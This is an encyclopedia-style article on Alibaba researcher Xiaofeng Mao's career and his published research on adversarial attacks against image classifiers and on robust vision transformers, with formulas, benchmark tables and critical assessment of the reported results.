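# Xiaofeng Mao: career and research on robust computer vision at Alibaba

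## Education, positions at Alibaba and collaborators

Xiaofeng Mao is a computer vision researcher at Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. Mao studies why image models fail on manipulated or unfamiliar pictures and how to reduce these failures. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021), by Mao, Qi and colleagues, introduces a new image model, and *EasyRobust* (2025) presents a software toolkit for building and testing such models. Mao has published from Alibaba since at least March 2019. Very little information about Mao's career before then is public.

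### Basic concepts

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label such as "cat". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy on such inputs. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the attacker's task as starting with a picture that the model labels correctly and finding another close to it that the model labels wrongly. A common way to define "close" is to cap the change to any single pixel value, and researchers write this cap as ε. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a cap of 16 counts as small, but one of the teams in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) warned that even this can spoil the look of a picture.

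Two standard attacks, FGSM and PGD, use the model's gradients. A gradient shows, for each pixel, whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would increase the model's error. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) computes the gradient g once and shifts every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

PGD (projected gradient descent) takes several smaller steps of size α. It computes a new gradient at each step, and if a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, it sets that pixel back to the limit:

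x(t+1) = clip( x(t) + α · sign(g(t)) )

The gradient changes as the picture changes, so PGD usually finds adversarial examples that FGSM misses. PGD also takes more compute, since ten steps need ten gradient computations.

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that a model still classifies correctly. Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly, but only 350 after an FGSM attack on all of them with ε = 4, and 100 after a ten-step PGD attack with the same ε. Its ordinary accuracy is 80%, and its robust accuracy is 35% under FGSM and 10% under PGD, so a robust accuracy figure means little without the attack and its strength. Mao and colleagues report a similar gap for DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, with 72.2% ordinary accuracy and 22.3% robust accuracy under FGSM. A vision transformer is an image model that cuts a picture into patches and uses self-attention to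 weigh each patch against all the others.

Adversarial training is the most direct countermeasure. In each round of training, the developer runs an attack such as PGD against the current model, then trains the model to label the resulting images correctly. This makes training take much longer.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and it involves no attacker. The ImageNet-Sketch test set, for example, measures how well a model trained on photographs recognises drawings of the same objects.

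### Education and first papers

The public sources found do not give Mao's university, degree or year of graduation. Mao is third author of *Fine-Grained Fashion Similarity Prediction by Attribute-Specific Embedding Learning* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2021), an article in IEEE Transactions on Image Processing. Journal articles often include short author biographies, but the preprint of this one lists only workplaces. Bibliographic records of two other journal papers, from 2018 and 2023, do not mention education either. Mao's GitHub account, vtddggg, shows projects but no information about schooling.

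The June 2024 version of dblp's *Xiaofeng Mao*, a page in a widely used computer science bibliography, combined several people of that name. It listed the Alibaba papers alongside work on robot hands, lithium-ion batteries, railway radio and the control of an underwater vehicle. These unrelated papers are easy to set aside. Two image-processing papers written with Zhiwei Liu, from 2022 and 2023, are harder to attribute, because their subject is close to Mao's but none of the other authors appears on the Alibaba papers. Automatic profiles have the same problem. Rankless' *Xiaofeng Mao* counts 30 papers and 557 citations, but four of those papers are in aerospace engineering, so the totals are not reliable for this researcher.

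The earliest paper that is probably Mao's is *Semantic invariant cross-domain image generation with generative adversarial networks* (2018), on generating images in one visual domain from another while preserving their meaning. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two models trained against each other, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. The co-authors were Shuhui Wang, Liying Zheng and Qingming Huang. The bibliographic record gives no affiliations, so it does not confirm that this is the same Mao, but two other facts suggest it is. Wang, of the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote with the Alibaba researcher in 2020, and the first Alibaba paper also uses a GAN.

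That paper appeared in March 2019 and went to ICASSP, a signal-processing conference, the same year. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Bilinear Representation for Language-based Image Editing Using Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, wanted to change a picture so that it fits a sentence, for example by putting the woman in a fashion photograph into a white sleeveless dress. The system has to combine features of the picture with features of the text. Earlier systems did this in fairly simple ways. Concatenation, in effect, adds a text-dependent amount to each image feature. FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) also multiplies each image feature by a text-dependent factor. Mao and colleagues used a bilinear layer instead, in which every image feature can interact with every text feature. If f stands for the image features and c for the text features, each output of the layer is

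o = f W cᵀ

where W is a matrix of learned weights. They argued that FiLM corresponds to the special case in which W has a rank of at most two, which leaves it a narrow range of interactions. (The argument is looser than it looks, because the matrix they construct contains a value from the input picture and so changes from one picture to the next.) A full W for every output would need too many weights, so they built each one from two thin matrices and set the maximum rank themselves.

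The inception score measures how recognisable and varied generated images are. With the rank capped at 256, it rose from FiLM's 2.59 to 2.76 on birds, from 4.83 to 6.26 on flowers and from 8.78 to 11.63 on fashion photographs. Only the gain on flowers exceeded the error margins. The score does not measure whether an edited picture matches its sentence, so the paper relies on a selection of examples to show this. The project's code is in the vtddggg account, which links the account to Mao.

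The turn to adversarial examples came in November 2019, when the same group, without one of its members, published a method for detecting them. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces*, started from the idea that adversarial examples lie in unusual regions of a model's internal feature space. Earlier detectors described these regions with formulas that people had designed by hand. One estimated the local dimension of the region (LID), another the distance of an image from the centre of each class (MDA). Mao and colleagues trained a small transformer to do the describing. For each image under test, the system

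- finds its nearest neighbours among a library of labelled images, 50 of them in the final setting
- records each neighbour's distance, class label and place in the ranking
- passes this list to the transformer, which estimates the probability that the image is adversarial.

The training data also included images with random noise, labelled as normal, so that the detector would not classify every noisy image as an attack.

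On FGSM the new detector had little room to improve, since both older methods already scored above 92 in every test (100 is perfect and 50 is guessing). Its gains came on harder attacks such as C&W, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network. Against C&W on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the detector scored 82.89 with one network, compared with 72.64 for LID and 62.16 for MDA. On the much larger ImageNet, however, LID scored 72.30 with one network and the new detector 63.79. The new detector also did better than the older methods on most attacks it had not seen in training, though some of those scores were close to guessing.

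The last test assumed an attacker who knows how the detector works. Only 16% of the adversarial examples got past it, compared with 72% for LID and 80% for MDA. The comparison is less even than it appears because the search for neighbours has no usable gradient. The researchers had to attack their own detector with an approximation, and a better one might have got more examples through. A year later, Mao and colleagues named hidden gradients as a well-known source of false security.

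Mao also continued to work on topics other than robustness. He, Dong and colleagues compared clothes by one chosen feature, such as the collar or lapel, instead of by overall appearance. They had copyright protection in mind, because someone who copies a design often copies only part of it.

### Alibaba Security and AAIG

Six papers from March 2019 to October 2021 list Mao's affiliation as Alibaba Group, without a department. Dong and colleagues add the city, Hangzhou. For 2022 to 2024, dblp lists further papers with the same circle of co-authors, the latest in the 2024 volume of the International Journal of Computer Vision. It does not record workplaces, but Mao probably stayed at Alibaba through these years.

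Alibaba Security has practical reasons to study attacks on image models. According to BestHub's *How Adversarial Attacks Threaten AI*, a reposted article and so a weak source, its Turing Lab uses adversarial examples defensively in captchas, the small puzzles that separate people from bots. The lab adds perturbations that leave the captchas readable to people but greatly reduce the success of automated solvers.

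AAIG, the Alibaba Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory, is newer, announced on 13 July 2021 according to Synced's *Alibaba Announces the Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory* (2021). Its research areas include adversarial learning, the combined analysis of several kinds of data, causal networks, and the fairness and interpretability of algorithms. The Hong Kong investment site uSMART, in *阿裏(09988.HK)成立人工智能治理與可持續發展實驗室*, gives the lab a longer Chinese name, meaning the laboratory for AI governance and sustainable development. The site also describes Green Net, a product that identifies risky content, which Alibaba uses and sells to other companies.

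The interests of AAIG and Alibaba Security clearly overlap, but neither account of the launch explains whether the laboratory grew out of the security arm, belongs to it or is separate from it.

No source found names Mao as a member of either unit. The closest link is EasyRobust, a copy of which is hosted on AAIG's GitHub page, Alibaba-AAIG. The original is in Alibaba's main account, and Mao features it on vtddggg. This connects the toolkit to the laboratory but doesn't establish that Mao worked there, since the AAIG page shows no public members. The 2019 and 2020 papers predate the laboratory's launch.

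### Collaborators

Mao's robustness papers have a fairly stable group of co-authors. The years below are for joint publications listed in dblp up to June 2024. A preprint and its later conference version can have different years.

| Collaborator | Joint papers | Part in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Yuefeng Chen | 2019–2024 | Most frequent second author on Mao's own papers; first author of the 2021 ImageNet competition report |
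| Hui Xue | 2019–2024 | Usually the last author |
| Yuan He | 2019–2023 | Usually next to last, until 2022 |
| Rong Zhang | 2022–2024 | Often next to last on the later papers |
| Xiaodan Li | 2020–2023 | First author of a 2020 paper on detecting deepfake videos |
| Gege Qi | 2021–2023 | Second author of the Robust Vision Transformer paper; later first author of work on speech recognition and audio attacks |
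| Ranjie Duan | 2021–2023 | First author of a 2021 paper on attacking image models with a laser beam |
| Hang Su | 2020–2023 | Outside partner at Tsinghua University in Beijing |

In computer science papers, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is often the most senior. That would probably make Xue the head of the group, but the papers list no job titles. The 2021 paper by Mao and colleagues lists Chen, Xue, He, Li and Qi under Alibaba Group. Duan was then at Swinburne University of Technology in Australia, and another co-author, Shaokai Ye, was at EPFL in Switzerland.

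In 2021 Alibaba and Tsinghua organised public contests in which teams attacked image models, and Mao and Su both co-wrote the reports on them. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), written by participants in one of these contests, also names Alibaba and Tsinghua as the contest's organisers. In June 2021, according to Synced, AAIG and Tsinghua released a shared platform for testing attacks and defences. The partnership also produced work without Mao, including *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which lists Su as corresponding author and Chen, He and Xue from Alibaba as co-authors.

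## Research on attacking image classifiers

Security researchers at a company attack models, including their own, because a defence that withstands weak attacks may fail against stronger ones. In tests by Mao and colleagues, a model trained with a method called MMA kept 50.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD. AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, reduced the same model's accuracy to 41.44% with the same ε. Testing with PGD alone would have overestimated the model's robustness by almost nine percentage points. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* that most defences soon failed against stronger attacks or attacks adapted to them.

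Mao's 2019 detector of adversarial examples had a related problem with attacks missing from its training data. Mao and colleagues trained it on BIM, a multi-step version of FGSM, against one network and tested it on C&W attacks against another. It scored 84.31, but only 58.84 when they swapped the two networks.

### Generating attacks with a network

FGSM and PGD compute new gradients for every picture. An attacker can instead train a second network that produces the harmful change in one pass and, once trained, doesn't need access to the target model. An earlier system, GAP, required a separate network for each wrong label the attacker might want. In *GAP++* (2020), Mao, Chen and colleagues trained one network for all of them. They adapted the design from Mao's 2019 image-editing work, replacing the input sentence with a target label.

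The network receives a picture x and the wanted label and returns a change Δx. The system scales this change down if it exceeds the limit ε:

x′ = x + Δx · min(1, ε / ‖Δx‖)

It then feeds x′ to the target model, which stays fixed, and adjusts the attacking network until the model tends to return the desired label. When any wrong label will do, the network receives zeros instead of a label and learns to aim for the class to which the model gives the lowest probability.

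On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1 (pixel values presumably run from 0 to 1), GAP++ reduced one network's accuracy from 92.9% to 18.0%, compared with 20.1% for GAP and 83.6% for FGSM. GAP++ did not beat GAP for every network and attack strength. It was poor at producing a chosen label. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, its reported success rate for five target labels was between 11.6% and 13.3%, about the same as for five separate GAP networks. The comparison left out slower attacks such as C&W, and the researchers acknowledged that their examples transferred poorly to other models. The practical gain was reduced training, because one GAP++ network could replace several GAP networks.

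### Composite Adversarial Attacks

*Composite Adversarial Attacks*, the most substantial of Mao's attack papers, appeared in May 2021 in the proceedings of AAAI, a general artificial intelligence conference. Mao and colleagues argued that researchers who choose and tune attacks by hand tend to choose badly and so misjudge how secure a model is, and they used a search algorithm to choose the attacks instead.

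AutoAttack is an ensemble: it applies several attacks and keeps any result that fools the model. A composite attack runs them in sequence, and each attack starts from the picture that the previous one produced:

s(x) = A_N( … A_2( A_1(x) ) … )

An early attack can push a picture close to the boundary between two classes, which gives the next attack a better starting point. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with FGSM and a spatial attack, which shifts and rotates the picture. Their example model is 90% accurate. The best single attack reduces its accuracy to 65%, the ensemble of both to 56%, and the spatial attack followed by FGSM to 30%.

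The search draws on 32 base operations. Six attacks cap the change to any single pixel, and six cap the total change across the picture (the l2 norm). Another 19 have no common cap and include 17 kinds of image damage, such as fog and blur. The last operation does nothing, so a sequence can be shorter than the maximum. For the capped attacks, the search also chooses a strength and a number of steps, with eight possible values for each. A three-place sequence drawn from the six per-pixel attacks and the empty operation has (8 × 8 × 7)³, or about 90 million, possible combinations. Changes add up along the sequence, so after each attack the system cuts the total back to the permitted ε if necessary.

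Mao and colleagues wanted attacks that were cheap as well as strong. The search therefore minimises

L = −(number of pictures misclassified) + α · (total number of steps)

where α sets the price of a step. They used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm. It starts with 20 random sequences, recombines and mutates the better ones, and adds ten new sequences in each of up to 40 generations. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the best sequence left a robust accuracy of 49.18% after a search of three GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Two other search methods, Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning, took five GPU-days each and reached only 50.02% and 51.44%. The best of 100 random sequences left 52.09%, slightly worse than plain PGD, so putting attacks in a row achieves little unless the choice is good.

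The winning sequence for CIFAR-10 is 50 steps of MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at one wrong label after another, then 25 more steps of the same attack and 125 steps of a C&W variant. The C&W variant uses a different measure of progress, and the researchers found that mixing measures helped. The sequence does not include FGSM, the weakest candidate.

They tested the method on 11 defences. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 for four of them, all forms of adversarial training. AdvTrain is the standard form, TRADES balances robustness against ordinary accuracy, MMA is designed to move the class boundaries away from the training images, and Semi-Adv adds unlabelled data. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

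| Attack | Gradient computations | AdvTrain | TRADES | MMA | Semi-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1,000 | 51.95 | 53.47 | 50.04 | 61.83 |
| AutoAttack | 4,850 | 49.25 | 51.28 | 41.44 | 59.53 |
| Ensemble of base attacks | 800 | 49.58 | 51.51 | 41.56 | 60.12 |
| Composite, one sequence reused for all | 800 | 49.18 | 51.19 | 40.87 | 59.45 |
| Composite, new search for each model | not given | 49.18 | 51.10 | 40.69 | 59.38 |

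The composite attack improves on AutoAttack by less than one point of accuracy for all seven CIFAR-10 defences in this test. Sequencing also contributes less than it does in the worked example. With the same 800 gradient computations, the composite attack beats the ensemble of base attacks by 0.2 to 0.9 points, compared with 26 in the example.

The reduction in computation is larger. The paper describes the method as six times faster than AutoAttack, which matches the ratio of 4,850 to 800 gradient computations. That figure excludes the three GPU-days of searching. The search time matters little to someone who reuses the published sequence, but a new search for every model would cancel the advantage.

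On ImageNet, the reused sequence left robust accuracy about two points lower than AutoAttack did, at 38.30% versus 40.03% on one model and 19.41% versus 21.54% on another. The test used 1,000 images, so two points correspond to about 20 of them. When the attacker could not see the target's gradients and had to prepare the images on a substitute model, the composite attack beat the ensemble by at most 0.6 points and lost to it in one of six pairings.

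The most striking result came from attacks without a common cap, which Mao and colleagues tested on the two leading defences from a public contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles. Both models were almost perfectly accurate against each base attack on its own, but their accuracy fell to around zero against sequences such as fog, more fog and then a black-box attack called SPSA. The researchers concluded that the defences had overfitted to the individual attacks in the contest. This is fairly convincing, although three distortions in sequence are also a harsher test than any one alone. The paper includes some of the attacked pictures to show that people can still recognise them, but reports no test with human judges.

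### The white-box competition

In the two contests that Alibaba and Tsinghua ran in 2021, the public could compete to develop stronger attacks. The contests were part of a workshop at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Su (2021), in *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K*, also names the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign as an organiser. The prizes totalled $100,000.

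Mao's role is only partly documented. Mao is the second author of the report on unrestricted attacks and the tenth author of the report on white-box attacks, in which the attacker can see the model's gradients. Neither report describes each author's contribution. CVPR's *Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems* (2021) lists Hui Xue and Yuan He as Alibaba's organisers, but not Mao.

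In the white-box contest, teams submitted code that attacked 15 defended models, 13 trained on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. The best 100 teams then attacked 15 secret models, so they couldn't tailor their code to known defences. The final 20 teams' attacks were run on the secret models again, using 10,000 images from each dataset. The score was the average share of images that the models misclassified. Each attack could use fewer than 100 gradient computations per image on average, about an eighth of what the composite attack had needed. All the models used adversarial training, partly because it doesn't obscure gradients or make predictions random, so the contest did not test other kinds of defence.

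More than 1,600 teams took part. The top six scored within about a fifth of a point of each other, from 50.887 to 51.104. The third-placed team explained this by estimating that about half of the pictures were easy to attack and about 40% almost impossible, so the remaining 10% decided the ranking. Several leading entries saved their limited computation for these. The winners, for instance, skipped pictures that looked too hard and began with large steps that they gradually reduced.

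A later paper, *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, gives results for a large CIFAR-10 model on which AutoAttack left 65.78% accuracy. The paper's attack lowered this by another 0.09 points with about a sixth of the gradient computations. By 2022, then, strong attacks gave nearly the same estimate of such a model's robustness, and most of the progress was in speed. All these figures are for models of that period and are not a guide to systems in use in 2026.

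### Attacks beyond small perturbations

Real attackers may not behave as most of this work assumes. Someone who wants to fool a camera in the street usually cannot edit the image file, and an attacker who can edit it has no reason to keep every pixel within ε of its original value. Mao co-wrote papers that make both points.

The objection that attackers lack access to the image is less serious for a company like Alibaba than for a carmaker, since anyone who uploads a picture to an online shop controls every pixel of it. It is a strong objection for cameras, and *Adversarial Laser Beam* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2021), which Duan worked on as an intern at Alibaba, addressed it. Earlier physical attacks mostly relied on printed stickers, which someone has to attach to the object and which stay visible until the camera passes. Duan and colleagues asked whether a beam of light, switched on briefly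 from a distance, could have the same effect.

They first added simulated beams to 1,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet50, a widely used classifier, had labelled correctly. Using only the model's confidence scores, they found an effective beam for 95.1% of the pictures, after an average of 834 queries.

In later tests with real laser pointers, the attack worked every time indoors against a black background, though these tests covered only three objects: a banana, a conch and a stop sign. Outdoors, it succeeded in 77.43% of attempts on a stop sign.

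The errors had two main causes. Sometimes the beam's colour combined with the object's own texture, so the model classified a king snake under yellow light as corn. In other cases the beam itself resembled another of the model's classes, such as a candle or a spotlight.

*Code and model for "Adversarial Laser Beam"* (2021), by Duan, Mao and colleagues, credits Mao with the defence part of the project. As a defence, the researchers trained ResNet50 on pictures with randomly placed beams. Full adversarial training would have required searching for the worst beam at every step, which they considered too much computation. The attack's success rate fell from 95.1% to 77.2%, and its average number of queries rose to 2,576. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose slightly, from 78.19% to 78.40%.

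The study shows that an attacker can fool a classifier without altering the image file. It does not show that a beam would make a self-driving car miss a stop sign, the danger the paper describes, because the experiments used a general image classifier and not a driving system. The researchers acknowledged that their method was still limited in moving scenes. Light attacks of this kind also need dim surroundings and fail in full daylight.

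The second competition dealt with the limit on pixel changes. Chen and colleagues allowed teams to alter ImageNet pictures as much as they liked, provided that people could still see what was in them. The teams had to prepare their pictures without details of the models they were attacking. In the first two stages a program calculated the score:

score = 100 × success rate × naturalness × similarity to the original

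Because the three factors were multiplied, a team could not make up for ugly pictures with a high success rate. The similarity term also kept teams from submitting unrelated adversarial pictures found online. In the final, five people compared each altered picture with its original, voted on whether its meaning had changed, and rated its quality. Only pictures that fooled the model earned points.

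About 100 teams made 3,007 submissions. Human judgement clearly affected the ranking. The team GoodAdv had the lowest success rate of the top five in both earlier stages but came second because most of its pictures looked good. AdvRandom won with 2,210 points, 44% of the maximum of one point for each of 5,000 pictures, so even the best entry was far from reliably fooling the models with pictures that people found acceptable.

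AdvRandom's method was also conventional. It tried pixel limits from 4 to 64 on the 0 to 255 scale and stopped at the smallest one that fooled a separate set of test models. Its members explained that they used the size of the change as a substitute for human perception because no precise formula for perception exists. The contest had removed the fixed limit, but the human scoring still rewarded small changes.

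## Building and training more robust vision models

From 2021, Mao and mostly the same co-authors also worked on defences. They tried to make image models more robust through the choice of architecture, the training method, and the way a finished model is adapted to a new task.

### Patches and self-attention

A vision transformer typically cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. A self-attention layer computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of the second token's value flows into the first:

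Attention(Q, K, V) = Softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all N tokens, and d is the dimension of each query and key. QKᵀ is an N × N table of matching scores. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a range that suits training. The softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by V gives the weighted averages of the values.

A model runs several self-attention calculations in parallel, each called a head. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Self-attention alone doesn't account for a patch's position in the image, so the model also needs some form of position encoding. Many models add a class token, which gathers the information for the final label.

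### Testing the components of a transformer

By 2021 researchers had proposed many improved vision transformers but had mostly judged them by ordinary accuracy and how much computation they needed. Mao and colleagues found that some of the improvements reduced robustness. For example, PVT-Small and DeiT-S were equally accurate on clean images (79.9%), but under the FGSM attack PVT-Small scored 26.6% and DeiT-S scored 40.7%.

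To find the causes, the researchers changed one component of the small model DeiT-Ti at a time and trained each variant. The table shows the main results. mCE is the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, a test set of artificially degraded images, and lower is better.

| Change to DeiT-Ti | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 71.1 |
| Convolutional patch embedding | 73.6 | 23.2 | 6.8 | 69.2 |
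| Convolutional feed-forward layers | 73.9 | 31.9 | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Average pooling instead of a class token | 72.4 | 28.4 | 12.0 | 70.0 |
| Eight heads instead of three | 73.9 | 25.2 | 8.2 | 67.7 |
| Last two blocks at lower resolution | 74.8 | 24.3 | 6.8 | 66.9 |
| First four blocks at higher resolution | 73.4 | 17.0 | 2.3 | 76.8 |
| Local-window attention | 69.1 | 21.0 | 9.0 | 76.9 |

A convolution combines each position with its neighbours. In the patch embedding, the step that turns patches into tokens, it helps the model detect edges and corners. In the feed-forward layers, it passes information between neighbouring tokens without restricting self-attention. This second use brought the largest gain. Average pooling takes the mean of the final tokens, which makes the result less dependent on where an object lies. Adding attention heads helped up to eight, but twelve did slightly worse.

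The resolution results favour a staged design, in which later blocks work on a coarser grid. Early blocks on a fine grid raised clean accuracy but made the model easier to attack. Local-window attention, which the Swin transformer uses to save computation, lets a token interact only with others in the same window. Mao and colleagues concluded that it harms robustness, perhaps because it breaks links between distant parts of a picture. The variant with local windows did worse on every test except PGD, where it scored 9.0% against 6.2% for the model without them.

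Removing position encoding lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 20.3% to 12.0%. The type of encoding made little difference, with four types all scoring between 21.5% and 22.3% under the FGSM attack.

The study gives one figure per variant and no error margins, so differences of about a point, such as the convolutional patch embedding's gain under FGSM, are weak evidence. The effect of the convolutional feed-forward layers is much larger and has some independent support. In *TransNeXt*, Shi (2023) replaced such layers in another transformer with gated layers that had no convolution, and the mCE rose from 55.0 to 59.5. Adding a convolution to the gated layers reduced it to 54.6. Part of this effect may come from position information, because the model's attention layers had no other position encoding. Shi also found almost no benefit from using more heads.

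### Position-aware attention scaling and patch-wise augmentation

Mao and colleagues combined the five helpful changes into the Robust Vision Transformer (RVT). They then added two techniques of their own and marked the result with an asterisk, RVT*. The first, position-aware attention scaling, replaces the usual position encoding and changes the attention formula to

Softmax(QKᵀ ⊙ (W_p / √d)) V

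W_p is an N × N matrix of learned multipliers, one for each pair of positions, and ⊙ multiplies each matching score by the corresponding entry of W_p. Q, K, V and d are defined as before. The scores in QKᵀ depend on the picture, while W_p is the same for every picture.

The multipliers are meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant patches that an attack has activated. If two patches have scores of 4 and 3 after division by √d, the softmax gives them weights of 73% and 27%. Multiplying the scores by 1 and 0.1 changes them to 4 and 0.3, and the weights to about 98% and 2%. This soft mask, as Mao and colleagues call it, filters only positive scores, because a multiplier of 0.1 would raise a score of −3 to −0.3 and give that patch more weight.

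Ordinary augmentation crops, flips or distorts each training picture as a whole. Mao and colleagues kept this step and then applied patch-wise augmentation, which alters individual patches. Each patch had a 10% chance of a slight crop and resize, a 10% chance of a horizontal flip and a 10% chance of added random noise.

The augmentation contributed far more than the new attention formula, position-aware scaling. In separate tests on the smallest RVT, the scaling raised accuracy under FGSM from 34.8% to 35.3%, while the versions with patch-wise augmentation scored between 41.3% and 42.0%, with noise alone scoring highest. ImageNet-C also includes random noise among its corruptions, so it is a slightly weaker test of how the model handles corruptions it didn't see in training.

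### How robust the model is

The smallest models show the size of the gains. All three need about the same computation per picture.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.7 | 72.2 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 71.1 |
| RVT-Ti | 8.6 | 78.4 | 34.8 | 11.7 | 58.2 |
| RVT-Ti* | 10.9 | 79.2 | 42.7 | 18.9 | 57.0 |

Under the PGD attack, RVT-Ti* classifies about three times as many images correctly as DeiT-Ti, but it still misclassifies about three quarters of the images it gets right without the attack.

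RVT-Ti* also has almost twice as many parameters as DeiT-Ti, which could account for part of the gain. The next size up is a fairer comparison, since RVT-S and DeiT-S both have 22.1 million parameters. Under FGSM, RVT-S scored 51.3% and DeiT-S 40.7%, so the design does help. The two added techniques raised the FGSM score by 7.9 points in the smallest model but by only 0.5 in RVT-S.

The attacks were weak. They changed each pixel value by at most 1, presumably on the scale from 0 to 255, and PGD took only five steps. The AutoAttack tests in *EasyRobust* allow a change of 4. A small vision transformer that Mao's team trained adversarially kept 39.20% accuracy in those tests, though its clean accuracy fell to 66.43%. The tests do not include RVT, which had no adversarial training. RVT's results show that some architectures are less affected by tiny adversarial changes, but not that RVT would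 withstand a determined attacker.

Mao and colleagues claimed first place on the ImageNet-C leaderboard for RVT-S*, which had an mCE of 49.4, compared with 53.6 for the best earlier entry. However, the earlier entries they list were all built on ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. RVT-S* led ConViT-S, another transformer, by only 0.4. At the largest size, RVT-B* scored 46.8 and ConViT-B 46.9, though RVT-B* was well ahead under PGD, at 29.9% versus 20.8%.

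Comparisons between transformers and convolutional networks depend heavily on training. In the RVT results, two versions of ResNet-50 with the same number of parameters scored 12.2% and 36.3% under the FGSM attack. When Bai and colleagues trained transformers and convolutional networks the same way in 2021, the transformers' advantage under attack disappeared but their advantage under distribution shift remained, according to the summary in *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025). *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise found models with a transformer more robust to image corruption than those with a ResNet.

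### Later architectures

Other researchers soon built on RVT. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) found in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* that RVT and similar models rely on very few tokens. Adding noise to a picture could completely change which tokens FAN, a newer robust transformer, relied on. This complicates the case for position-aware scaling, which was meant to concentrate attention on the important regions.

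Guo and colleagues proposed two remedies. One averages each token with its neighbours, over an area the model chooses for each token, so that more of the picture contributes. The other adds a training penalty when different tokens draw on the same sources. Together they reduced the mCE of the largest RVT from 46.8 to 44.7 and added only 0.3 million parameters. FAN, with little more than half of RVT's parameters, had an mCE of 46.1 even without the remedies.

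The table compares larger models trained on the standard ImageNet data. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

| Model | Year | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | mCE | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-B* | 2021 | 91.8 | 82.7 | 46.8 | 28.5 |
| RVT-B* with both remedies | 2023 | 92.1 | 83.1 | 44.7 | 32.7 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid with both remedies | 2023 | 50.7 | 84.3 | 43.7 | 42.3 |
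| TransNeXt-Base | 2023 | 89.7 | 84.8 | 43.5 | 50.6 |
| EVT-L | 2026 | 101 | 85.8 | 42.7 | 55.5 |

EVT, from *Advancing Vision Transformer with Enhanced Spatial Priors* (2026), also multiplies attention by a matrix that depends only on position. But its multipliers follow a fixed rule, shrinking as the distance between two patches grows. EVT applies them after the softmax, so a small multiplier always reduces a patch's weight. The smallest EVT, with 15 million parameters, has an mCE of 49.2, slightly better than RVT-S*, which has 23.3 million parameters.

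Later models have therefore clearly overtaken RVT on corrupted and unfamiliar images. The robustness results for TransNeXt and EVT do not include FGSM or PGD, so it is less clear whether later models are also harder to attack. Mao's team slightly improved RVT-S* by retraining it for *EasyRobust*, which lowered its mCE from 49.42 to 48.22.

### Discrete Adversarial Training

Adversarial training usually makes a vision model less accurate on ordinary pictures. A ResNet-50 trained with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel has a clean accuracy of 63.86%, compared with 76.13% after normal training, and its mCE is also worse. Language models do not show this pattern and can even improve with adversarial training. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, suspected that this is because text is discrete. An altered sentence resembles a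 typing error that people really make, unlike a photograph with calculated pixel noise, which resembles nothing a camera produces.

Their method, Discrete Adversarial Training (DAT), which they presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, gives pictures a similar vocabulary. It uses VQGAN, an existing model that converts a picture into a grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the closest entry in a learned codebook. The 16,384 entries serve as visual words. A decoder then turns the words back into a picture. If Q stands for this whole conversion, each training step works as follows:

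1. VQGAN converts the picture x into its reconstruction x̂ = Q(x).
2. The system scales the classifier's gradient on x̂ to get the perturbation δ.
3. VQGAN converts the perturbed picture, x_adv = Q(x + δ), and some visual words now differ.
4. The classifier trains on x_adv with the correct label.

Choosing the closest codebook entry is an abrupt step with no usable gradient. Even with a workaround, computing gradients through all of VQGAN would more than triple the memory and computation. Mao and colleagues assumed that x̂ is almost identical to x and applied the gradient for x̂ directly to x. Training still takes 3.5 times as long as normal, compared with 11 times for ten-step adversarial training. At the standard setting, only 3.8% of the visual words change. The trained classifier does not need VQGAN.

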